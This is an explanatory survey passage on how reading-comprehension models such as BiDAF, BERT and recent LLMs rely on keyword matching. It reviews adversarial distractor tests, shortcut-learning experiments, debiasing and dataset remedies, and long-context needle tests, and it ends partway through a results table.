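BERT's reported scores on AddOneSent range from 52.6 to 72 across sources, even though AddOneSent has no worst-answer rule. The spread may come from differences in training or in which samples each team counted, so it is safer to compare scores within one source than across sources.

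Bowman used these figures to criticise other researchers for still citing Jia and Liang's 2017 result as if it described current systems. The sixteen models from 2017 had no pretraining like BERT's. The one that did best on ordinary questions scored 39 on AddSent, while XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019, scored 69, which halves the error.

Later results are mixed. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that a model of BERT's size, after training aimed at such distractors, scored 89.89 EM on AddSent, compared with 90.73 on ordinary SQuAD questions. But *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4's F1 on multi-step questions fell by 14 points when four plausible but irrelevant paragraphs were added.

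### Rewording the question

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, objected that adding a distractor makes a passage unnatural. They kept the original passages and reworded the questions in two ways.

For the first test, Gan and Ng used a neural network to paraphrase SQuAD questions lightly and kept 1,062 paraphrases that two annotators both judged to have the same meaning as the original. For the second, they found passages containing a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appeared near the wrong answer.

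One of the 56 is about the television series *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, its episodes "have been televised since 1963", and the series was filmed for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. A model correctly answered 2009 when asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", but answered 1963 when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

The table gives F1 for three models. DrQA is another network from before BERT.

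| Model | Light paraphrase: before | After | Words from near a wrong answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 38.3 |

The second test is close to a direct test of keyword matching, because the passage and the answer stay the same while the question's words now match the wrong part of the passage. It also avoids the problem of similar names, because it changes no names. But the test is small, with BERT falling from 46 exactly right answers to 32, and BiDAF from 42 to 17. Gan and Ng also chose the passages for their potential to confuse and did not report how well people do on the new questions, some of which might mislead a hurried reader too.

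The first test is weaker evidence about matching than its name suggests, because some of the paraphrases keep all the keywords. One, for example, only changes "cannot uphold" to "has not been able to uphold". The drop of two to three points therefore does not measure what happens when the shared words disappear.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to that. They replaced adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases with synonyms, in either the question or the answer sentence, without searching for the most harmful replacements. BERT scored 82.7 on ordinary questions, 73.1 on those with synonyms and 48.8 on those with misleading changes in meaning, such as AddSent's. The three groups contain different questions, and a program chose the synonyms, so some synonyms probably changed the meaning. Still, the loss from synonyms was less than a third of the loss from misleading text. BERT seems to be hurt far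 more by a misleading sentence that matches the question than by the lack of an exact match in the answer sentence. This agrees with the ablation results, in which BERT still found most answers without the shared lexical words.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, ran a similar test on 23 more recent language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had a version of Llama 3.3, one of the models tested, rewrite 1,000 SQuAD items with synonyms, and told it to leave technical terms and the answer in the passage unchanged. F1 fell by 3.38 points on average, and by 2.72 when they instead changed the sentences' grammar and kept the words.

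Kostić and colleagues concluded that the models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. On SQuAD the two losses differ by only 0.66 points, so most of the support for this conclusion comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the losses were 7.72 and 1.64. Some of the MMLU loss may come from damage to the questions, such as one in which the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities".

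### Ordinary edits

All of these tests use changes designed to be difficult or at least thorough. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tests ordinary changes instead. It replaces SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping the questions whose answers still appear in the text. On SQuAD 1.1, the F1 of 16 models, including BERT and SpanBERT, fell by at most 1%.

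The scores changed so little partly because most edits leave the sentence containing the answer unchanged. Wu and colleagues compared SQuAD 2.0 questions on which an edit caused at least one model to fail with questions that every model got right before and after the edit. Among the answerable questions, editors had left the answer sentence unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. Ordinary editing also seldom produces a second sentence with nearly the same words as the question and a different answer, which AddSent and TASA always supply.

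## Why do models learn to match words?

Keyword matching usually gives the right answer on SQuAD's training questions, but using the relations between words would work at least as well. The data alone therefore don't explain why models learn to match keywords.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, proposed that models learn shortcuts such as word matching first because they take less training to learn than real reading skills. If a shortcut is enough to answer most of the training questions, too few errors remain to make the model learn anything better.

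The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. BiDAF and BERT learn by reducing a loss, which for the start of the answer is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct position. The pressure to raise that position's score is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the pressure is 0.5, but once a shortcut has raised p to 0.99 it is only 0.01. From then on the question has almost no effect on the model, even if the model has ignored most of its words.

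Lewis and Fan (2019) had already made this argument in *Generative Question Answering*. One of their examples is a SQuAD passage in which the producer Michael G. Wilson denies that a film script was changed to please the Mexican authorities. The question asks which Bond producer would not confirm the change. Wilson is the only producer mentioned, so a model can answer from the word "producer" and learn nothing from the rest of the question.

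To test the idea, Lewis and Fan trained models on about 1,000 SQuAD questions whose answer was the only date in the passage, then tested them on passages with several dates. BiDAF scored 43.8 F1, hardly better than the 42.1 from always choosing the first date. Lewis and Fan's model scored 72.5. It has to predict every word of the question from the passage and the answer, so its loss stays high until it has accounted for the whole question. But their model also contained a pretrained language model, which BiDAF did not, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap. The experiment also concerns answer types rather than keywords.

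The effect also occurs outside language. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. When the horizontal position was enough to separate the classes, the network did not use the vertical position.

### Pairs of easy and hard questions

SQuAD does not label which questions a shortcut can solve, so Lai and colleagues built two datasets from it, one for keyword matching and one for answer-type matching. Every item has a shortcut version and a hard version, and the hard version is meant to require recognising a paraphrase. They made the paraphrases by machine translation, from English to German to Chinese and back to English.

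For keyword matching, they chose items whose answer sentence contained at least 75% of the question's content words. They paraphrased that sentence and kept the item only if the paraphrase still contained the answer and no more than 25% of the question's content words. In the hard version, the paraphrase replaces the original sentence. The shortcut version contains both sentences, so a model can find the answer by matching keywords or by understanding the paraphrase.

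One question is "Why do these defections occur?" The shortcut version includes the sentence "Most of these defections occur because of economic or financial factors." The hard version has only "Most of these errors are caused by economic or financial factors." A reader of the hard version has to connect "occur" with "caused by" and "defections" with "errors", but "errors" is a mistranslation rather than a paraphrase. Someone could still answer by looking for the only cause in the text.

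For answer-type matching, they used questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where", and paraphrased the question instead of the answer sentence. The hard version keeps the whole passage. For the shortcut version, they kept the answer sentence but deleted any others that mentioned the type of answer asked for (a person, time or place), leaving the answer as the only candidate.

The keyword dataset has 7,562 pairs for training and 952 for testing, and the answer-type dataset has 6,306 and 766. Lai and colleagues checked 20 pairs from each training set by hand, 80 questions in all, and found that 76 could be answered. The shortcut worked for 36 of the 40 shortcut versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard versions required recognising a paraphrase.

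These counts imply that all four unanswerable questions were hard versions, which is one in ten of the hard versions checked. Bad translations therefore probably account for some of the difference in scores between the two kinds of question. But the six hard questions that needed no paraphrase would make the difference smaller.

### More shortcut questions in training

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and the smaller BERT on mixtures containing from 0% to 90% shortcut versions. They ran each combination five times.

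On the answer-type dataset, BiDAF's F1 on hard questions fell from 69 to 55 as the share of shortcut versions in training rose from 0% to 90%. Its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse on hard questions as the share rose. Both models' hard-question scores also fell on the keyword dataset, though Lai and colleagues describe these trends only as similar and don't discuss figures.

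One of the hard questions is when Martin Luther graduated. According to the passage, he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. After training on hard versions alone, BiDAF connected "graduate" with the degree and answered 1506. When more than 70% of the training questions were shortcut versions, it used only the word "when" as a cue to look for a date, and got the question wrong.

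Raising the shortcut share to 90% also cuts the number of hard questions from about 6,300 to about 630. But the shortcut versions contain the same paraphrases as the hard ones, so the models saw roughly as many paraphrases in every mixture and just needed them less often as the shortcut share rose. The result therefore supports the claim that models fail to learn a skill when they can do without it.

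Lai and colleagues also make the stronger claim that shortcut questions hinder models from learning the harder skill. Testing this would require training a model on only the 630 hard questions. If that model scored below 55, the shortcut questions would have helped.

Even when BiDAF and BERT trained only on hard versions of the answer-type questions, they did much better on the shortcut versions. Lai and colleagues suspected that the models were guessing among the names or dates of the right type, which always works when there is only one. They made a new dataset by replacing the entities in the hard passages with random ones, so that the answer to a "who" question might be "America". Guessing by type no longer worked, and models trained only on hard versions did about equally well on both kinds. The difference still grew as the share of shortcut questions in training increased, so guessing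 doesn't explain the main result.

### What the models learn first

To compare how easy the two kinds of question are to learn, Lai and colleagues trained BERT on either the shortcut or the hard versions of 1,000 pairs and scored it on those same training questions. On the answer-type dataset, BERT reached 90 F1 after 250 training steps with the shortcut versions and 350 with the hard ones.

Lai and colleagues also limited how much information BERT could use for its final choice by blanking out some of the 768 numbers, or hidden units, that represent each token in its last layer. On the shortcut versions, 96 units were enough for 91 F1, but BERT needed 384 on the hard versions. They treat the number of units as a proxy for model size, but it is a loose proxy because all the lower layers kept their full size.

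BERT also needed fewer steps and fewer units to learn the shortcut versions in the keyword dataset, but matching may not be the only reason. Those shortcut passages contain the answer twice, and the training procedure adds the probabilities of both copies, so a model guessing at random would have twice the chance of being right. In the answer-type dataset, the shortcut passages are shorter and contain fewer plausible answers, which would make them easier to learn by any method.

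In the last experiment, the team tracked the scores of BiDAF and BERT as they trained on mixtures with 10% or 90% shortcut questions. In all eight combinations of model, dataset and mixture, scores at first rose much faster on shortcut questions than on the others. The gap then narrowed slightly in four combinations and stayed about the same in the other four.

For BiDAF on answer types, most of the gap between F1 on shortcut questions and F1 on hard questions opened in the first 300 steps. In the 90% mixture, F1 on shortcut questions then stayed at about 85, and F1 on hard questions hardly changed over the next 800 steps. In the 10% mixture, F1 on hard questions rose above 60, and the gap shrank from 27 points to 24.

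The clearest example of keyword matching is a question about defections. BERT, trained with 10% shortcut questions, could answer the version with the matching sentence after 380 steps but needed 630 for the version without it. However, this is a single question with a faulty translation. The early gap appears in both datasets, but any easier set of questions would produce one. It is more telling that scores on hard questions stopped improving when shortcuts could solve most of the training set.

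### Word matching compared with other shortcuts

Word matching may not be the shortcut that models learn most easily. When Shinoda and colleagues compared three shortcuts, BERT and RoBERTa most readily learned to look for the answer in the first sentence, and they acquired much of this habit within several hundred training steps.

Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn, using a set of questions that only that shortcut could solve. They trained a model on a small part of the set, recorded the probability p it gave each correct answer in the next part, then retrained it on everything so far and repeated the process. The sum of −log₂ p over all the answers estimates the description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. A model that learns quickly has a lower total because it gives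 correct answers high probabilities early on. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits, which are comparable only within a dataset because the sets differ in size.

| The only shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking in the first sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
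| Answer-type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

On SQuAD, word matching is almost as easy to learn as position for BERT, and easier than position for RoBERTa. On Natural Questions, it is far harder than position and about as hard as answer types. Its rank therefore depends on the dataset. It also depends on the model's pretraining, since BERT and RoBERTa have the same design.

Another of Shinoda and colleagues' experiments suggests why a normally trained BERT shows so little preference for the first sentence. They trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share of counterexamples, meaning questions on which a given shortcut fails. For position, once 70% of the training questions were counterexamples, BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it failed. For word matching, at almost every share they tried, BERT still did better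 on questions where the shortcut worked.

About two thirds of SQuAD's answers lie outside the first sentence, which is close to that 70% for position. But only about a quarter of its questions are counterexamples to word matching, by Sugawara and colleagues' slightly different measure. Ordinary training on SQuAD may therefore stop models from relying on answer position but not from matching words.

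Some of the remaining difference could arise because questions that closely match the text are easier for people too. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) checked this by scoring SQuAD's human annotators against one another on questions with and without each of seven cues, including the number of words shared with the passage and the distance from the answer to the nearest question word. People's scores differed considerably for only one cue, the length of the answer. The questions' natural difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, although neither of the two word-matching cues is quite the one that Shinoda and colleagues tested.

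Models may also have a head start in recognising shared words. Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts in multiple-choice tests: choosing the option that shares the most words with the text, and choosing an option that contains a telltale word, such as "and" in RACE. The models relied more on shared words early in training and more on the telltale word later. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that attention may let a pretrained model detect repeated words from the start, whereas it needs hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" is more common in right answers.

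### How closely the habit follows the training data

Another experiment, in *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022), tested keywords specifically, using unaltered SQuAD text. The researchers recorded where each answer lies relative to the nearest word that also occurs in the question, including function words. They then trained BERT on only the 33,256 questions for which that word comes before the answer. This model scored 2 to 4 F1 points lower than a BERT trained on all of SQuAD on test questions with the same arrangement, and 12 to 21 points lower where the nearest shared word came after the answer or inside it. BERT had learned to use shared words and also which side of them the answer lies on.

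Even if models learn shortcuts first, they might drop them with more training. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* reports that this happens when models judge whether one sentence follows from another. After one pass through the training data, the smaller BERT was right on 97.3% of the test pairs where high word overlap pointed to the right label and 3.6% of those where it pointed to the wrong one. After six passes, the figures were 62.0% and 43.5%. The gap shrank by 75 points, but about half of that came from lower accuracy on the pairs where overlap helps.

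Longer training made almost no difference in reading comprehension, while model size mattered much more. The same study used questions that share most of their content words with a SQuAD 2.0 passage, and had ELECTRA, another pretrained model, judge whether the passage answered them. The smaller version was 37.1 points more accurate on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones after one training pass, and 35.9 after six. For the larger version, the gaps were 18.1 and 18.8. The larger version's gap had been wider halfway through the first pass, so it may have come to rely less on matching words very early in training.

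The amount of training data may also matter. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network adopts a more complex rule only when it has enough data for the rule's better predictions to outweigh its complexity. They did not test question answering, but if the argument holds there, experiments with 5,000 or 7,000 questions would overstate how much a model trained on all of SQuAD relies on shortcuts.

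In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained the larger RoBERTa on each of six full datasets and measured how much its accuracy on SQuAD fell when a shortcut was unavailable. The average fall across several shortcuts, including keyword matching, was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, but 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results.

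This fits poorly with the idea that models match words mainly because question writers copied the passage, because TriviaQA and SearchQA take existing questions and find text for them afterwards. Searching for text can also introduce word overlap, as Rondeau and Hazen warned, but Natural Questions also starts from existing questions, and the model trained on it relied on shortcuts no more than the SQuAD model did. Štefánik and colleagues found that none of dataset size, passage length or format explained why some training sets produced so much more reliance on shortcuts than others.

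## Can training or better data remove the reliance?

If models match keywords because this works on most of their training questions, training them on questions where it fails should make them do it less. Researchers have tried to reduce keyword matching by adding distractor sentences to training passages, changing the training procedure and collecting different questions. Most of these remedies raise scores on at least one difficult test. It is harder to tell whether the models then match keywords less or have learned some other shortcut that works on that test.

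### Training on distractors

Jia and Liang used the automatic steps of AddSent, without the crowdworkers' corrections, to make a distractor for each SQuAD training question. They then trained BiDAF on the original and altered passages together. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary passages hardly changed.

Jia and Liang then tested the retrained BiDAF on a variant that put the distractor at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. It scored only 39.2, about five points more than a BiDAF trained without distractors. Jia and Liang suggested that the retrained model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, in which case it was otherwise still matching keywords.

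In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both regularities by inserting each training distractor at a random place and taking its fake answer from SQuAD's other answers of the same type. Their model was related to BiDAF but stronger, and it used word vectors from a pretrained language model. A fifth of its training examples contained distractors. The table gives the model's F1 after three kinds of training.

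| Training data | No distractor | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With varied distractors | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

After training on AddSent distractors, the model lost 28 points when the distractor moved to the start of the passage and another five when the fake answers changed, so it had mostly learned the distractor's position. It scored about 77 in every case when trained on varied distractors instead.

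However, all the test distractors still come from AddSent, which swaps words in the question and uses fixed rules to turn it into a statement. Models can learn to spot such swaps fairly easily. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) trained and tested three models on mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions. The best model scored 89.6 F1 when a program had made the unanswerable questions with AddSent's kinds of swaps, but only 67.6 when people had written them. Wang and Bansal's model may therefore have become good at recognising AddSent's sentences without becoming much better at reading.

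Cao and colleagues replaced some of SQuAD's training passages with versions altered by their own attack, TASA, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. With a suitable proportion of altered passages, BERT did better on both TASA and AddSent without losing much on ordinary questions. This could reflect a more general improvement, since the two attacks build their distractors differently. It could also mean that the model learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage, which is where both attacks put the distractor. For the same reason, a high AddSent score after training on similar distractors, such as the one Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported in 2026, is hard to interpret unless the model also does well when the distractor is elsewhere in the passage.

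### Training with a biased helper

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained without distractors. They first built a weak helper model that could use only the shortcut. For SQuAD, the helper scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving rare words more weight, and gave every word in a sentence the same score. They then trained the main model, an updated BiDAF, together with this helper. If the main model gives position i the probability p(i) of being the start of the answer, and the helper gives it b(i), the combined probability is

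q(i) = p(i) × b(i) ÷ Σ p(k) × b(k)

where the sum runs over all positions k. The end of the answer has its own formula of the same form. Training reduces the loss −log q for the correct position but adjusts only the main model, which then works alone at test time.

The helper changes which questions the main model learns from, because the pressure to raise the correct position's score is proportional to 1 − q instead of 1 − p. Suppose the main model gives each of two candidate positions a probability of 0.5. If the helper gives the correct one 0.9, then q is also 0.9, and the pressure falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the helper gives it only 0.1, the pressure rises to 0.9. The main model therefore learns most from questions where the shared words point to the wrong sentence, and learning to match words itself would do little to lower the training loss.

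Multiplying the probabilities is justified if, for any given answer, the overlap features and the rest of the evidence are independent. Clark and colleagues thought this assumption was often too strong. In an artificial sentence-pair task, they planted a cue to the label and a sign that showed when the cue was unreliable. When the sign was present, the main model learned to counteract the helper. Tested without the helper and with a random cue, it gave an average probability of 22.5% to the label the cue indicated. An unbiased model would give that label a third, so the main model had become biased against the cue.

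Clark and colleagues therefore had the main model learn how much weight to give the helper on each question x, by raising the helper's probability b(i) to a learned power g(x). When g(x) is 0, the helper has no effect. On SQuAD, the model learned to keep g(x) close to 0 and went on using the shortcut. They prevented this with a penalty that grows as the helper's adjusted probabilities become more even. With the penalty, the average g(x) on AddSent rose from 0.13 to 5.16.

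| Training method | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 | Ordinary SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 42.54 | 53.91 | 80.61 |
| Simple product | 47.17 | 57.74 | 78.63 |
| Learned power | 42.25 | 53.51 | 80.39 |
| Learned power with penalty | 51.84 | 60.66 | 75.94 |

The best version gained 9.3 points on AddSent and lost 4.7 on ordinary questions. However, Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using test results, because they had no separate set of similar questions. They also made the helper in the table ignore numbers and pronouns, because they knew that AddSent's distractors never share these with the question. The simple product with a helper that counted all words used neither piece of information about the test. It gained 1.9 points on AddSent and lost 2.4 on ordinary questions.

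Some loss on ordinary questions is understandable, because shared words are useful evidence even for a careful reader. Clark and colleagues also point out that the main model learns little from questions the helper can already answer, which in effect shrinks the training set. They would prefer a method that made the model answer those questions in a different way from the helper.

Someone also has to identify the shortcut before building a helper model for it. Ho and colleagues describe later versions that skip this step by using a very small or briefly trained model as the helper, on the assumption that it will have learned mostly shortcuts. Their survey lists 13 remedies for shortcuts in reading comprehension. It gives Jia and Liang's distractors as the test for five of them, more than for any other named test set, so much of the evidence for these methods concerns one kind of distractor.

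### Questions without an answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues added 53,775 unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to stop models from just choosing the span most related to the question. Crowdworkers had to write questions that referred to things in the paragraph and had a plausible wrong answer there, so that models couldn't use word overlap or answer type to identify them as unanswerable. For example, one paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It never names the treaty, so "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is unanswerable, but the act is a plausible wrong answer.

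"Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD" reports that the best model tested scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, while the same design had scored 85.8 on version 1.1. People scored 89.5 on version 2.0 and 91.2 on version 1.1. Models have since passed the human score on version 2.0, but this doesn't show that they stopped matching words.

To test this, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on each version of SQuAD, then tested them only on answerable questions, with added distractors much like those of AddOneSent. The table gives F1 with the distractor present.

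| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, made to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on SQuAD 2.0 led the models to give fewer wrong answers and decline to answer instead, which at first made them look worse. With SQuAD 1.1 training, the distractor changed BERT's answer from right to wrong on 28.7% of the questions. With SQuAD 2.0 training, it did so on 10.9%, but on another 14.7% BERT switched from the right answer to "unanswerable". When Tran and colleagues removed the option to decline, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored about five to seven points higher than those trained on SQuAD 1.1.

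The models had apparently learned to detect that the distractor did not answer the question, but they often failed to find the sentence that did. Tran and colleagues suspected that the models chose one sentence by its overlap with the question and judged mainly from that sentence whether the question was answerable. They tested this by adding a sentence that repeated most of the question but had "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice "is typically left independent", the added sentence says that "base64 choice is typically left not independent." F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, and on 38% to 45% of the questions the models switched from the right answer to "unanswerable".

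Training on SQuAD 2.0 seems to have added a check for whether the question can be answered, but the models still match keywords first. The check may be partly a shortcut too. Sen and Saffari found that most of the training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, so the models may have been reacting to the negation itself.

### Questions from people who had not seen the passage

Natural Questions avoids the most obvious source of shared words, because people typed its questions into Google without a particular passage in front of them. It still has only modestly fewer near-verbatim matches than SQuAD. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) labelled 100 questions from each of several datasets by hand. The passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions and 42% of those from Natural Questions.

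Shared words can still mislead models trained on Natural Questions, but seemingly less than they mislead models trained on SQuAD. When Cao and colleagues trained BERT and SpanBERT on each dataset and attacked them with TASA, BERT lost 24 F1 points on Natural Questions and 37 on SQuAD, while SpanBERT lost 18 and 29, respectively. Part of the difference may arise because TASA works by editing or copying shared words, so it can change less when there are fewer of them.

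Models may also have replaced some keyword matching with another shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues compared three shortcuts and found that, on Natural Questions, looking for the answer in the first sentence was much easier to learn than matching words.

When Tran and colleagues tested their three SQuAD 1.1-trained models on questions from Natural Questions, without training them on that dataset, distractors still lowered the models' average F1 from 60.6 to 27.6.

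### Questions written to defeat a model

Bartolo and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions that a model trained on SQuAD would get wrong. A worker wrote a question and marked the answer, and the model answered immediately. If the model's answer scored above 40% F1, the worker had to try again. The team did this with BiDAF and the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions for each model.

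The resulting questions contained fewer cues for keyword matching. Only 8% of the sampled questions that BiDAF got wrong used nearly the same words as the passage did to state the answer. On average, the longest run of words that a question shared with its passage fell from 3.0 words in SQuAD to 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Workers were told to avoid words from the paragraph, which may explain some of this, but SQuAD's writers had received similar advice. Fewer of the answers were dates, names or numbers, which also makes answer-type matching less useful.

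Removing easy questions from the training data evidently helps only if the model can learn another way to answer. BERT scored 49.3 F1 on unseen questions from a set that had defeated BiDAF when it was trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions, and 61.1 when it was trained on 10,000 questions from that set instead. Its SQuAD score fell only from 82.7 to 80.6. The same change in training data lowered BiDAF's score from 15.7 to 11.6 on similar questions and from 54.3 to 20.9 on SQuAD.

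RoBERTa did best when trained on a mixture of SQuAD and all three new sets. It scored 86.9 on SQuAD, about the same as when trained on SQuAD alone, and 74.1 on the BiDAF set, where people scored 78.5. On the questions written against RoBERTa, it scored 52.7 and people scored 73.7.

These results show that BERT and RoBERTa can learn to answer more questions for which close matching is not enough. The experiments measured accuracy, not how the models found their answers, so they do not show whether the models would still choose a distractor that closely matches the question. Some of the questions were also hard for one trained copy only because of chance differences in training. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same SQuAD data with different random numbers, it answered 18.9% of the test questions in the BERT set exactly right, although the original copy had missed every one.

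### Generated questions

Programs can write training questions far more cheaply than people can, but training on those questions can increase a model's reliance on keyword matching. Shinoda and colleagues examined four sets of machine-written questions, each containing between 432,000 and 1.2 million. The questions in all four sets had more lexical overlap with their passages than SQuAD's questions do. The generators were trained on SQuAD's questions, and copying words from the passage helped them imitate those questions. Adding one of these sets to the smaller BERT's training data lowered its F1 on low-overlap development questions from 81.1 to 78.3.

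Shinoda and colleagues rewrote SQuAD's training questions by replacing content words that also appeared in the passage with random synonyms from a dictionary. This gave them 70,000 extra questions. Some were clumsy, such as "How many text file remain classified?", in which "text file" replaces "documents".

On low-overlap test questions, the smaller BERT's EM rose from 70.9 to 73.6 and its F1 from 82.0 to 83.5. Its F1 on the other questions fell by 0.3 points, so the F1 gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 points to 0.9. BERT now also got the question about Foxconn's workers right, answering 2010 instead of 2009.

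However, the EM gain is only about 20 questions, because few test questions have low overlap. One of the machine-written sets raised F1 on the same questions slightly more, to 83.9, even though its own questions had high overlap. The gain may therefore not come from reducing overlap itself. For the larger BERT, the synonyms raised test F1 on low-overlap questions by 0.7 points and lowered it on the rest by 0.9.

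### Checking a dataset before training a large model

Developers can also look for the problem before they spend much on training. *MRCLens* (Zhong, Wang and Xing, 2022) presents a tool that trains a fairly small network on a dataset and tests it on eight altered versions. On SQuAD, the network's F1 fell by 30.9 points when the tool inserted the whole question before a sentence that did not contain the answer. When the tool inserted only the question's nouns elsewhere in the passage, F1 fell by 17.5 points. It fell by 8.7 points with only the verbs and 7.5 with only the adjectives.

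Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network did not rely too much on the most similar sentence, because it still answered 39.7% of the questions exactly right with the whole question inserted into the passage. But the answer sentence still shared words with the question, and the sentence after the inserted question may often have lacked an answer of the right type, so even a program that matched keywords and answer types could have got some of these right. The tool also measures how one small network responds to a dataset, and its results may not carry over to a larger model, since BiDAF and BERT learned very different things from the same adversarial questions.

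## Do current language models still depend on shared words?

GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama are generative language models, which write an answer instead of marking one in the passage. Such a model estimates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × ...

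A generative model receives the instructions, the passage and the question in its prompt. Unlike BiDAF and BERT, it can use words that are not in the passage, and it can answer from what it learned in pretraining.

How models compare the question with the passage has changed less. Generative models use attention, as BERT does, so identical words have the same initial advantage in matching. The main difference is that in most generative models, each token can use information only from the tokens before it, whereas in BERT it can also use the tokens after it.

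SQuAD is no longer much use for telling the best of these models apart. A combination of BERT models passed the human F1 score in 2018, and the questions and answers have been online for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. SQuAD passages are also short, so a model that roughly understands the question can often find the right sentence without a matching word. This fits the small loss that Kostić and colleagues found when they tested recent models on SQuAD items reworded with synonyms. A missing match may matter more in a long text, where the model has to find the relevant sentence among thousands of others.

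### A hidden fact that shares no keywords with the question

In the usual test of long-text reading, called a needle in a haystack, researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask about it. Many models answer almost perfectly, but the question usually repeats words from the needle. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version in which the question doesn't repeat the needle's words.

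One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki, but the only word the two sentences share is "to". In a two-step version, the question is which character has been to the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles are about diet. In one, Yuki has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat fish-based meals.

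Modarressi and colleagues measured what share of a question's words also occur in the relevant text, and compared NoLiMa with other tests of long-text reading:

| Test | Question words found in the relevant text |
|---|---|
| ∞Bench, question answering | 96.6% |
| Original needle-in-a-haystack test | 90.5% |
| RULER, question answering | 80.9% |
| HELMET, questions on several documents | 68.9% |
| RULER, single needle | 57.1% |
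| BABILong | 55.3% |
| NoLiMa | 6.9% |

These figures include function words. The ∞Bench figure is also inflated because it compares the question with the whole document, and a long document contains most common words.

The questions were meant to be easy apart from the missing match. The team left out ambiguous places such as Cambridge, which could be in several countries. They made the haystacks from short extracts of ten books, after removing sentences with words close to the question's keywords and anything that suggested another answer. They put each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, so the 58 question-needle pairs gave 7,540 tests at each length. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name, so the scores are not comparable with EM or F1.

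The table gives accuracy for some of the 13 models in the main experiment and for three that the team added later (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick). The short-text score uses each question's best result at 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens, which makes the drop on longer texts look slightly larger than it is.

| Model | Short text | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
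| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
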